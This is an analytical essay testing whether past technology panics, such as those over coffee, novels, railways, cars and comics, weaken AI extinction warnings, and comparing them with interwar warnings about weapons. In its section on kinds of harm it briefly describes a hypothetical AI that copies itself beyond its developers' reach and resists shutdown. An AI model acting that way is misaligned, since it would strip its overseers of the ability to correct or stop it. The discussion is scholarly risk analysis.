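# Extinction warnings and past technology panics: does the difference in claimed harm break the comparison?

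## The comparison with past panics, and the objection to it

Many prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and the heads of several companies that build the technology, have warned that AI could kill every human being or permanently escape human control. People who doubt these warnings often compare them with past panics. They argue that railways, electric light, motor cars and radio also frightened the public, that most of those fears came to nothing, and that this one probably will too. The usual reply is that the older fears were about different harms. According to this reply, parents and doctors worried about corrupted children and damaged nerves, and workers worried about their jobs, but none of them thought a new technology would cause human extinction. The two sides therefore disagree about how much mistaken fears of one kind of harm can teach us about a fear of another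 kind.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the panic argument looks like this:

1. New technologies regularly draw public alarm.
2. The alarm has usually turned out to be unfounded.
3. AI is a new technology, and it is drawing public alarm.
4. So the alarm about AI is probably unfounded.

The argument is inductive. It reasons from past cases to a new one, so the AI warning could be right even if all its premises are true. The argument's strength depends on how well the old cases represent the new one. In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm has gone off forty times, thirty-nine times because of burnt toast and once because of a fire. When it goes off again, the reference class is the forty earlier alarms, the base rate of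 fire is one in forty, or 2.5 percent, and the household can reasonably check the toaster first. The panic argument applies the same reasoning to the AI warning, with past panics as the reference class.

A technology panic is a wave of public alarm about a new technology that later observers judge out of proportion to the harm. Careless versions of the argument point out that past panics all overstated the harm, but this is true by definition and implies nothing about an alarm that is still going on. The argument needs a reference class of all alarms about new technologies, including those that proved justified.

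Most people who make this comparison use an older term from sociology, "moral panic". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a moral panic as an episode in which a condition, person or group comes to look like a threat to society's values and provokes outrage far beyond the objective harm. The paper uses Stanley Cohen's model, in which a panic starts with a minor incident. The press exaggerates it, public figures condemn it, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic. The target in Cohen's model is usually a marginal group of people, so applying the term to a machine already extends its meaning.

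### Who has made the argument

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, made the comparison in December 2024, on a panel released as DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). She said fears of this kind were typical in the history of technology, and that "everything from trains to electricity" had been "considered the end of the world at some point". The DealBook Summit notes list Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the best-known extinction warning the year before, among the other panellists. The moderator, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, raised a related complaint. He said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". His complaint concerns earlier warnings about AI itself, so pointing out that fears of the railway were about a different harm does not answer it.

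The longest version of the comparison is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, put it at nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen wrote that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, by which he meant a social contagion that persuades people the technology is "going to destroy the world, or society, or both". He granted that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, since many new technologies have had bad results. He objected that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until people can no longer think clearly about it.

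"The world, or society, or both" groups very different predictions, which the rest of the a16z essay treats separately. Andreessen barely uses the record of cars and radio to answer the claim that AI will kill everyone. He argues that AI is mathematics and code without the drives that evolution gave to animals, that the people who issue the warning cannot say what would falsify it, and that their movement resembles an apocalypse cult. The precedents he does offer are Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the long Western tradition of sects that expected the end of the present world. Those alarms claimed harm on a comparable scale, but hardly any of them concerned a machine that somebody had built. He relies most directly on the history of technology when he discusses jobs. People feared the mechanical loom, then outsourcing in the 2000s, then automation in the 2010s, each time insisting that this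 time was different, and by late 2019, he says, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The objection that past and present alarms claim different harms applies to his argument about extinction but not to his argument about jobs, where the claimed harm is the same.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave a third version in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his readers written within days of Andreessen's essay. Ng said that he struggled to see how AI could bring about human extinction, and he endorsed Andreessen's point that a predictable moral panic follows each new technology. His examples were fears that novels would corrupt the young, that elevators would cause brain fever, that recorded sound would harm babies, and that the motor car was a "devil wagon" on a mission to destroy the world. He also recalled that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned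 about AI some ten years earlier. The new wave of fear felt similar to him but more intense, and it had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Because he respected several of those scientists, he planned to speak with people who might explain the danger to him.

So Ng accepted the comparison and, in the same paragraph, named one way AI did not fit it. The difference he noticed is in who raised the alarm, not in what the alarm claims. Ng took the scientists' support as a reason to keep an open mind. But Luccioni and LaCroix observe that the loudest voices behind talk of catastrophic AI risk include the chief executives and investors of the leading laboratories. They conclude that the alarm works as marketing, since a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful. Their explanation fits company heads better than it fits university researchers with nothing to sell.

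*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes current fears of AI as comparable to past fears of the steam engine and, above all, nuclear energy. Steam engines blew up and put people out of work, while nuclear physics produced a weapon that could destroy cities. A reference class that includes both therefore already contains more than one kind of claimed harm.

### The objection

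The objection is that the panic argument counts the wrong kind of cases, because past technology alarms predicted different harms from the AI alarm. A person can therefore accept all three premises and still deny the conclusion. The objection disputes an unstated assumption in the numbered steps, that the AI alarm is an ordinary technology alarm and nothing known about it sets it apart.

One of the plainest statements of the objection came in October 2025, on an internet forum about AI risk. A commenter was responding to an article that defended the "doomers" of the past, arguing that people who predicted moral decline had often been right by their own standards, because the values they cared about did fade. The commenter objected that the article conflated doomers who predict an apocalypse with those who predict moral decline, and took all its examples from the second group, when AI doomers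 belonged in the first. Modern apocalyptic doomers had usually been cranks and had never yet been right, the commenter conceded, but fear of nuclear war was perfectly rational even though the war had not come. The commenter thought the real debate was whether AI was more like the Rapture or more like nuclear war.

This exchange is useful because the distinction counted against an article friendly to doomers. If correct predictions of moral decline do not support a prediction of extinction, then mistaken ones do not refute it. Anyone who uses the distinction to dismiss past panics that proved mistaken also has to stop citing those that proved right.

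Another commenter in the thread gave the best answer to this objection. Sceptics, the commenter wrote, claim that people lean towards apocalyptic thinking and overestimate the threat of anything new, and they can hold this while accepting that some technologies did harm. The commenter added that rebutting the claim requires collecting unbiased data instead of picking examples. If people do lean that way, the subject of each past alarm matters less, because the same weakness of judgement produced them all. A scare about novels would then be some evidence about the judgement of people who now worry about AI, even though nobody expected a novel to kill them.

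Another reply to the panic argument often appears alongside the one about claimed harm. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptical arguments, puts arguments from history in their own category and calls them "shaky ground". It argues that AI progress is exponential and unpredictable, so people who trust that society will adapt as it did before are misplacing their confidence. Whether that is right doesn't depend on whether the old panics were about extinction or morals. The paper set out to sort sceptics' views by the type of mistaken thinking involved, so it was never likely to judge them favourably.

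### Four kinds of claimed harm

"Claimed harm" means the harm that people raising an alarm predict, whether or not it happens. Sorting claims into four kinds fits the cases that come up better than the commenter's two sorts of doomer, which are too coarse.

- A social-harm claim is a claim that a technology will damage morals, minds, health, work or social order, with humanity surviving. The belief that elevators cause brain fever is one.
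- A collapse claim is a claim that a technology will kill a large part of humanity or end civilization, with some people surviving. An example is the warning that a full-scale nuclear war would bring down industrial society and leave scattered survivors.
- An extinction claim is a claim that a technology could kill every human being.
- A loss-of-control claim is a claim that a technology will act against human wishes in a way that people cannot correct. An example is the warning that an AI system could copy itself beyond the reach of its developers and resist every attempt to shut it down.

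Hendrycks's non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released the clearest extinction claim about AI, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023, a week before Andreessen's essay. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so it commits its signatories to less than some of their critics suppose. The rest of the sentence groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, rather than with the subjects of past technology panics, such as elevators.

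Extinction and loss of control are different claims, though they often come up together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a group of experts under Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without anyone dying. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction, and might mean a grim future or one in which humans no longer count for much. Extinction does not require loss of control either. A group of people could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

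Many warnings about AI concern social harms rather than extinction. Andreessen lists the fears that AI will kill us all, ruin societies, take jobs, and increase inequality and crime, and only the first is about extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix mention the fear that AI companions will isolate their users, and cite findings that the initial worries were often exaggerated. Past panics are a very good reference class for alarms like that one. The objection that the harms differ, if it works, therefore protects only some warnings about AI from the comparison with past panics.

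### "Inapplicable" and "merely weaker"

Suppose the household with the oversensitive smoke alarm also owns a carbon monoxide detector, which goes off tonight for the first time. If the two devices have nothing in common, the smoke alarm's thirty-nine false alarms over burnt toast are no reason to doubt the detector. If one manufacturer built both around the same oversensitive circuit, the false alarms are some reason for doubt, though a weaker one than if the smoke alarm had gone off again. Past technology panics would likewise give some reason to doubt extinction warnings if the same causes produced both, even though the claimed harms differ.

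A discount weight, from 0 to 1, expresses how much one past case counts as evidence about a new, dissimilar case. At a weight of 1, forty old alarms count as forty; at 0.1 they count as four; at 0 they count as none. Calling the record of panics inapplicable to extinction warnings sets the weight at 0, so learning of a hundred forgotten scares over bicycles and comic books would give a person no reason to change their estimate of the danger from AI. Calling the record merely weaker evidence sets the weight somewhere between 0 and 1, so the hundred scares should make the person a little calmer, though much less calm than Guo's remark suggests. People who make the objection seldom specify which they mean, and "those panics were about something else" could mean either.

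Whether past panics are a fair comparison for extinction warnings depends largely on whether some common habit of mind is behind both. It also depends on the false-alarm rate, the probability that a harmless technology draws a given kind of alarm, which is easy to confuse with the base rate. If a household's smoke alarm sounds at 39 of 3,900 harmless meals and at one real fire, its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, even though 97.5 percent of its soundings are false. If Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, the false-alarm rate for social-harm claims is very high, and such a claim is weak evidence of harm. The rate for extinction claims could be just as high or close to zero, and we can't find out which by counting social-harm scares, such as those about novels.

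If an extinction warning had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so a list of past extinction warnings can contain only those that proved false or are still unresolved. This bias, called an observation selection effect, complicates any attempt to replace the elevators with better-matched precedents.

Neither reading of the objection makes the AI warning true. Throwing out the whole history of panics would remove one reason for calm, but the warning would still be only as strong as the technical case for it. The objection's supporters also tend to take for granted that past panics claimed a different harm. If Guo meant her line about trains and electricity literally, the old alarms and the new one claimed the same harm. Ng's devil wagon suggests the same. Perhaps people in the nineteenth century did expect the railway to end the world, or perhaps "the end of the world" was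 a figure of speech then, as it is now. We can only tell from what the doctors, editors and preachers of the time predicted.

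## The harms that past technology panics claimed

The objection assumes that nearly all past technology panics claimed social harm and almost none claimed extinction. Later retellings are a poor test of this because they often overstate the harms that were claimed. Films For Action's *AI Panic Isn’t New*, the introduction to a video on the subject, places cars, telephones and early computers in "a long tradition of predicting collapse, chaos, and the end of civilisation". TechRadar's *12 technologies that scared the world senseless* says that somebody greets every new technology as "the end of the world as we know it", but gives as an example the fear that social networks are killing the art of communication.

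### Fifteen alarms

Two of the earliest well-documented alarms concern coffee. Res Obscura's *That Newfangled, Abominable, Heathenish Liquor called COFFEE* (2017) reprints the *Women's Petition Against Coffee*, a London pamphlet of 1674 that blames the drink for making men impotent. The pamphlet is mostly a joke, and many scholars suspect that a man wrote it, but it exaggerates a view that real opponents of coffee held. It also dismisses the idea that coffee-house customers threaten the government, saying they are too tame and talkative to plot anything. Charles II, however, ordered the houses to close in *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses* (1675) because "idle and disaffected persons" met there and spread false reports about him.

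Critics wrote about novels in a graver tone. *Novel Reading, A Cause of Female Depravity*, a letter published in the Monthly Mirror in 1797, blamed reading fiction for seduction, illegitimate births and broken marriages. The writer claimed to have seen three cases in three years. Hannah More, a writer on morals and education, thought that constant reading did harm even when the books did not openly attack the mind. In a volume printed in 1820, she compared the effect to "a mental atrophy", which was more dangerous because it was gradual.

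The historian Ralph Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, finds a common idea in the environmental, medical and social objections to railways, that they were unnatural and at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human body and mind. When the Stockton and Darlington line opened in 1825, according to TechRadar, people doubted that the body could stand 30 miles an hour. Victorian newspapers later warned of "railway madmen". History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”* describes a report about a passenger who accused others of theft and tried to jump from a moving train. Onlookers thought he had delirium tremens, but a series of sensational stories persuaded readers that fast travel was driving people insane, and some doctors warned that the jolting could damage the brain. Amy Milne-Smith, in *On the trail of madness*, treats episodes like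 this as "(micro) media panics".

Most of the twentieth-century examples come from collections of old press clippings. Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) draws on one of these, the Pessimists Archive, and Jason Feifer covers the early car in *Horseless Carriage*, an episode of the Pessimists Archive podcast. Supporters back the archive "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", so it has a reason to prefer fears that now look silly. For telephones, the sociologist Claude Fischer's history *America Calling* (1992) describes discussion questions that the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal order, drew up in 1926. The comics example comes from the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), and the video game example is an argument that Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, made in the late 1990s. The television entry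 paraphrases a common complaint as the blogger algon33 words it in *the doomers were right* (2025).

Few of these sources discuss whether the harm would be reversible. For the others, the last column relies on the remedy people proposed or on the nature of the harm.

| Technology and source | Worst harm claimed | Who would suffer it | Proposed mechanism | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
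| Coffee, 1674, reprinted in Res Obscura | Impotence and shrunken descendants | London's men, their wives and their offspring | The drink dries up the body | Yes, with a ban for men under sixty and a return to beer |
| Coffee-houses, 1675, in the *Proclamation* | Disturbance of the realm | The king's government; trades that lose working hours | Idle people meet and spread false reports | Yes, by closing the houses |
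| Novels, 1797, in the Monthly Mirror | Sexual ruin, and parents dying of grief | Young women and their families | Stories teach that love is fated and beyond the will | Not for the woman; perhaps for society, if old habits return |
| Railways, Victorian Britain, in History Facts | Insanity and violent outbursts | Passengers | Jolting and speed damage the brain | Doubtful for the victim |
| Electric power, New York, 1889 | Death by electrocution | Linemen and people in the street | Live wires overhead | Not for the dead; burying the wires would remove the danger |
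| Cars, 1904, in Feifer | Insanity | Drivers | The brain cannot keep up with the speed | Doubtful; drivers would fill the asylums |
| Electric light, 1914, in Axios | Addiction to night life | City people | Bright streets keep people up late | Yes, by a change of habits |
| Buses, 1926, in Axios | Loss of jobs | Railway workers | Buses take the railways' passengers | Yes, by restricting bus services |
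| Telephone, 1926, in Fischer's history | Decay of home life and of visiting | Families and friends | Calls replace visits | Yes, by a change of habits |
| Radio, 1927, in Axios | Murder | The killer's victims | Listening made a teenager "feel queer inside" | Not for the dead |
| Cars, 1929, Ilya Ehrenburg | The car will "wipe out the world" | Everyone, if he meant it literally | Road deaths that people stop noticing | No |
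| Comics, 1954, Wertham | Juvenile delinquency and violent crime | Children and their victims | Imitation and a dulled conscience | Yes, by keeping crime comics from children |
| Television, in algon33 | Loss of the ability to read | Viewers | Watching crowds out reading | Not stated |
| Internet, 1996, in Axios | Brainwashed children | Children in Iran | Material that they see online | Yes, by state control of access |
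| Video games, late 1990s, Grossman | Killings by children | Schoolmates and others | Play trains players to shoot and weakens the reluctance to kill | Yes, by restricting sales |

Fourteen of the fifteen claims are plainly about social harm, and the exception is a single sentence by a Russian writer. This is consistent with the premise that past technology panics claimed a different kind of harm than extinction warnings do.

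The claimed mechanisms of harm also could not have caused extinction. Coffee, novels, radio and comics were said to harm one user at a time, so people who avoided them were safe, or were in danger only from users. Cars and electric wires could kill bystanders, but only those close by. To cause extinction, a technology would also have to harm people who avoid it and live far from it, and none of these sources proposed a way that could happen.

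Many of the claimed harms were irreversible for the individual. The letter in the Monthly Mirror opens with verses about a woman who "falls to rise no more", and from 1797 to 1927 the claimed victims include the mad, the ruined and the dead. But every account, except perhaps Ehrenburg's, leaves some people unharmed and able to change course. The Swiss canton of Graubünden changed course twice. It banned cars in 1900, reaffirmed the ban in several referendums, and lifted it in 1925, according to the extract on the University of Chicago Press site from Brian Ladd's history of hostility to cars.

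Fifteen hand-picked examples can't establish a proportion, and nobody seems to have a better list. The forum post *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people who work on AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of technological doom, and none of them knew of one. The available collections also lean towards fears that make critics of new technology look foolish. That bias probably makes the result for extinction claims more reliable. An editor who wanted to embarrass the pessimists of 1910 would have included a prediction that the car would kill everyone, yet the closest example from the car's historians and the archive's podcast is Ehrenburg.

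### A search for the end of the world by train

In January 2025 a writer worried about AI tested Guo's remark about trains and electricity by looking for people who had feared that either would end the world. For trains, the writer looked for anyone at the advent of the railway who had proposed a plausible way it might literally do so, and found no one. The writer did find railway madness, along with speculation about it in medical journals and by-laws that confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. The writer conceded that this was a classic technology panic, with alarmed experts, an excited press and clumsy regulation, and that sceptics about AI could draw a fair analogy to that extent.

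The writer had higher hopes of finding fears that electricity would end the world, but searched every keyword that might connect it with millenarianism, the belief that the end of the present world is near, and found nothing. A long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, didn't help either. The fears the writer did find were about accidents. In 1889 a Western Union lineman died on New York's overhead wires in front of a crowd, and unease became what RealClearWire's *Four Strange Things Humans Used to Be Afraid Of* (2025) calls mass panic. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to persuade the public that his rival's alternating current was deadly. The writer thought the New Yorkers' alarm quite reasonable, given what they had seen, and wondered whether some "panics" were really cases of companies neglecting safety. The writer also searched for credible fears that civilian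 nuclear power would end the world and found none.

This is useful evidence, but a web search and a conversation with a chatbot cover nineteenth-century sources poorly. If a preacher called the locomotive a sign of the last days, the record would probably be in provincial sermons, revivalist tracts or newspapers in languages other than English, which such a search is most likely to miss. The writer was also confident of the answer before starting, and admitted that the search could not be exhaustive.

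The test was also stricter than the dispute requires. It required a plausible mechanism or credible concern, but the panic argument is about public alarm, whether or not the alarm was reasonable. If thousands of people had expected electricity to end the world for no good reason, that would support Guo's point, and the bad reason would strengthen it. The search can rule out, with some confidence, a well-known extinction alarm backed by experts, such as the one over AI. The railway historian Harrington's summary supports this, since he lists environmental, medical and social objections but no apocalyptic ones. There may still have been obscure prophecies.

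### The car that would wipe out the world

Some cases do use the vocabulary of apocalypse, so the result depends on how we classify them. Ng's "devil wagon" on a mission to destroy the world, which seemed to count against the premise, appears to combine two sources. Feifer describes a 1905 newspaper story headed "The Devilish Devil Wagon", which complained about dust settling on vegetables and oil running down to a bay, where clams took it in. The destruction of the world comes from a 1929 passage by Ehrenburg about road deaths, which Ladd quotes at length in *Autophobia* (2008). Ehrenburg wrote that people had first called the deaths catastrophes, then accidents, and would soon haul the victims away in silence while the car fulfilled its destiny. Ladd adds that few people shared this view of where civilization was heading.

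Read as a prediction, the passage says that cars will go on killing people and that the public will stop caring. This is a claim of social harm in the language of extinction, so the table would be misleading if it counted the language alone. Ehrenburg's failure to give a mechanism for killing everybody is not enough reason to exclude him, since the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* gives none either. A fairer test is whether the speaker, if asked, would say they meant extinction literally. The signatories of the AI statement presumably would. Ehrenburg's surrounding sentences, with their committees and neighbours wiping their noses, suggest that he would have thought the question missed his point.

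A claimed threat to "civilization" also needs careful reading, because it may not mean collapse. The English philosopher C. E. M. Joad called motoring "soul-destroying" in 1927, and Ladd writes that he saw motorists as mortal threats to civilized refinement. Joad was complaining about noise, bad manners, fat men in hotels and the loss of country walks. He claimed a social harm, the loss of something he valued very highly, which did not involve deaths. A claim of collapse would have to predict that cities, governments or food supplies would fail. Few people made such claims about the car, and neither Ladd nor Feifer quotes one.

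Two cases from the 1800s come close to a panic over losing control of technology. RealClearWire quotes the historian J. P. Sullivan on Americans of the 1880s, who hoped that electricity would improve society but worried that "they had no control over the pace and direction of this change". They feared that businesses and inventors would remake their cities without asking them. Nobody thought that electricity itself would resist being switched off, so this is also a claim of social harm. TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* describes a letter that the English novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863, which called for the destruction of every machine and a return to "the primeval condition of the race". Butler argued that machines were evolving and would come to stand to human beings as human beings stand to horses and dogs. That is a loss-of-control claim about technology in general,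 made a century before powerful computers, but the letter was at least half in jest and no panic followed.

### Degeneration and "race suicide"

Theories that modern life would make a people die out are the hardest cases to place. Degeneration was a nineteenth-century medical theory that drink, disease or nervous strain damaged parents in ways that their children inherited and that grew worse with each generation. In the influential version that the French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel published in 1857, the process ended in sterility and the family line died out. Two centuries earlier, the *Women's Petition* had jokingly warned that coffee would make the offspring of mighty ancestors dwindle into "a Succession of Apes and Pigmies". By the late Victorian period, respectable doctors were making similar claims seriously.

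Madness was also linked to the pace of modern work and travel. Milne-Smith's *Work and Madness* (2019), a study of overworked men from the 1860s to the 1910s, connects the period's fear of mental breakdown to wider talk of degeneration and modern life. She writes that this fear reached its height as asylums filled with incurable patients from the 1870s. Her companion essay, *Worked to the Point of Madness*, adds that hope of a cure faded in the second half of the century and that the diagnosis often ended a man's productive life. The claimed harm, which doctors could not cure and children would inherit, was far more permanent than a scandal over novels.

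"Race suicide" was an American phrase for a related fear, used by the sociologist Edward Ross in 1901 and made famous by Theodore Roosevelt. It referred to the falling birth rate among white Americans of old Protestant families, which its users blamed on city comforts, ambition and women's education, among other causes. They feared that immigrants and their children would take those families' place.

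Neither theory produced an extinction claim in this report's sense, because people would still exist in the futures they described. Those who warned of race suicide feared that other races would populate that future. Degeneration theorists differed over how far the damage would spread, but even Max Nordau, whose bestseller *Degeneration* (1892) blamed steam, electricity and the rush of city life for an epidemic of nervous exhaustion, expected the weak to die out and the strong to adapt. Most versions are therefore social-harm claims about health and inheritance. Where a writer believed that one people carried civilization and that its decline would bring everything down, we should record a collapse claim, despite the ugly premise.

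These two cases help the sceptic more than any others in this history. Doctors with university posts backed degeneration theory, which seemed to rest on the newest science. It predicted inherited and irreversible ruin, but its account of heredity was wrong. This counts against the claims that past panics had no expert support or concerned only temporary harms. However, the theory's proponents did not warn that everyone would die, and they blamed drink and poverty at least as much as any machine.

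### Why early panics made no extinction claims

One possible reason is that people had not yet thought of human extinction. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline based on his book, argues that the idea of our species going extinct naturally and permanently is recent. Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but they gave the end a moral meaning, and something of value always survived it, in heaven, in the gods or in a new creation. Plato wrote of cataclysms that wiped out earlier peoples as part of an endless cycle. Lucretius thought that our world would perish and in time be replaced. Even after astronomers accepted that planets could be destroyed, most educated people assumed that the universe was full of beings like us.

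Moynihan places the change in the middle of the eighteenth century. Montesquieu had imagined humanity dying out through infertility in 1721, but naturalistic speculation about extinction began in earnest in the 1750s, and many who took part still expected humans to evolve again. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would vanish for good, and in 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would strike. The idea reached popular fiction in the 1810s. According to Moynihan, the first proper depiction of such a catastrophe was Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature carries on.

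This explains why the coffee critics of 1674 and 1675 did not predict human extinction, an idea nobody around them had conceived. It may also explain why the Monthly Mirror's correspondent, writing only a generation after d'Holbach, did not mention it. It does not explain why the other twelve rows of the table contain no extinction claims, since novels had already depicted a last man by the time of the railway madmen.

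More importantly, people before the twentieth century seldom connected extinction with machines. The earlier dangers in Moynihan's timeline are mostly comets, plagues, infertility and a cooling planet. He credits the first speculation that human beings might destroy their own species to the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky in 1844, who had in mind overpopulation and exhausted resources. Ordinary people had little reason to think that inventions could decide humanity's fate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates that idea to about the 1860s, when trains, mass production and later electric light changed daily life in the cities. Benjamin Franklin had seen at the first balloon flights that air power would transform war, but he hoped it might persuade rulers to give war up. Just as technology began to look powerful, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) encouraged confidence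 that humanity would adapt and improve, and Moynihan writes that fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction. That would explain why the gravest alarms of the railway age were about madness and heredity. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* recounts how fears of humanity's end became common in the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic, but on Moynihan's timeline extinction became a matter of policy only with nuclear weapons.

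People who exaggerate a technology's dangers seem to stay within a type of harm that suits the technology. This counts against the objection that the absence of extinction claims means little because frightened people predict the worst disaster they can picture, and coffee's enemies could picture nothing worse than impotence and sedition. By 1954 everyone could picture something worse. Wertham wrote about comics less than a decade after Hiroshima, in a country that was practising air-raid drills, and he predicted juvenile delinquency. Critics of television, video games and the early internet could picture the same catastrophe, and they predicted bad reading, violence and brainwashing. Even in the seventeenth century, writers could draw on the Book of Revelation, but neither coffee text does, although the *Women's Petition* calls the coffee-houses "Stygian". Four modern cases are few, but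 they suggest that the false-alarm rate for extinction claims is well below the rate for social-harm claims.

### Harms that later generations stopped counting

Some of the harms that past panics claimed did happen, according to the article by Algon33 that the forum commenter in the previous section objected to. Television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, coffee-houses bred revolution, machines put textile workers out of work, and books made memorising long poems rarer. Algon33 thinks the benefits were worth it, but adds that this is a modern judgement. Our ancestors would find our lives impoverished, Algon33 says, because we no longer sing together for entertainment as they did and children no longer roam alone.

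Some of these verdicts are too quick. The article gives no evidence on whether television ruined difficult reading, and coffee-house talk was at most one cause of any revolution. The blogger also concedes that people often said "coffee shops will destroy society" when the prediction they could support was that coffee shops would ferment rebels. But several alarms in the table also predicted changes that happened. The professor of 1914 said that electric light would keep people up late, and it does. The correspondent of 1797, who longed for stiff stays and covered elbows, would find every fear confirmed on a modern street.

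The medical predictions are easier to score than those about customs and morals, because whether fast trains cause insanity does not depend on anyone's values. A change in custom that one generation feared may be one that the next enjoys. The definition of a technology panic has the same problem, because later observers judge whether the alarm was out of proportion. Suppose that, of twenty old alarms, twelve predicted illnesses that never appeared and eight predicted changes in custom that did happen. An observer who likes the new customs will count all twenty as false alarms (100 percent), while one who shares the alarmists' values will count only twelve (60 percent), even though they agree about what happened.

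An extinction claim avoids this difficulty, because whether any humans are alive does not depend on anyone's taste. Loss of control is a harder case. In Butler's letter the machines are kind masters, and humans are probably better off as their domestic animals than they were in the wild. People born into that life might well look back on his call to destroy the machines as a panic.

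## Warnings that weapons and industry would end civilization

While doctors and editors were warning about cars, radio and comics, other people were warning that technology could kill everyone or bring down civilization. These warnings became common after the First World War, and most concerned weapons or heavy industry. They are closer precedents for the AI warning than a scare about novels, so their outcomes matter more. Humanity survived all of them, but for different reasons. Some of the claims were wrong, in other cases people acted in time to limit the harm, and in others the feared event hasn't happened yet but still could.

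### The next war

Winston Churchill made the best-known extinction claim of the period in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, published in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine in 1924. He wrote that mankind had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert, quoted by the historian David Freeman in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (2010), thought that nothing else Churchill wrote at the time had as much impact.

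Churchill was mostly writing about weapons that nobody had built. In the essay, reprinted in a later collection (transcribed by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023), he imagines an orange-sized bomb with the force of a thousand tons of cordite, pilotless aircraft steered by radio onto cities, and laboratories preparing anthrax for cattle and plague for whole districts. He thought nations that feared for their existence would use anything they had, and that some of these agents might be uncontrollable once launched. But he also made a weaker claim of collapse, that an evenly matched war might "cause an immeasurable diminution of the human race". Many later warnings also vary between predictions that everyone would die and that most people would.

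Churchill's 1924 essay forecast weapons very well. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and Japan spread plague in China. The essay's forecast of extinction has never been properly tested. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, though more people were alive in 1945 than in 1924. But the armies held back much of what Churchill feared, and only two atomic bombs were ready in time to be used against cities.

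J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist who had fought in the trenches, is harder to classify because he expressed many of his fears as questions. Haldane (1923), in *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, asked whether mankind had released a monster that might "hurl him into the bottomless void". He wondered whether a new star he had seen from India was a world whose inhabitants had run "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity". In 1925, in a book defending chemical warfare, he wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save humanity from annihilation. Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, quotes that sentence in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* and notes that it came two decades before the first atomic test. In his next lines, though, Haldane wrongly predicted that scientists would be lecturing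 to holiday parties on the Moon before anyone learned to use those forces.

Haldane also changed his mind about collapse. In 1923 he thought that a worldwide collapse of civilization would probably just postpone the problems of science for a few thousand years. By about 1930, according to Moynihan, he noted that if civilization fell, nothing guaranteed that an advanced one would return. The novelist H. G. Wells predicted that repeated wars would lead "either to complete extinction or to a degradation beyond our present understanding". This forecast is so broad that it would be hard to prove wrong.

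Stanley Baldwin made a narrower claim, which events did test. The history blog Airminded points out that he was a former prime minister holding a different cabinet post when he spoke in a disarmament debate in November 1932. In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) argued that enemy aircraft could bomb any town within reach in the first five minutes of a war. He said "the bomber will always get through" because defenders would have to search up to hundreds of cubic miles of air for each sector, often through cloud. The only defence, he said, was to kill the enemy's women and children faster. He did not expect treaties to help, because a desperate nation would use any weapon it had. He predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization and that air power would do more of the damage than any other force.

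The next war came seven years later. In 1937 British planners expected air raids to kill about 600,000 people in two months, but the Blitz killed a little over 40,000 in eight. Allied bombing later killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan, and European civilization survived. In a Palladium essay on the life cycle of an apocalypse, Ben Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about seven percent of Europe's population, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War. He thinks new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of those deaths. Baldwin was right that governments would bomb cities whatever they had promised, but wrong about the result. His prediction of collapse is the most clearly mistaken one in this history because the event he feared took place.

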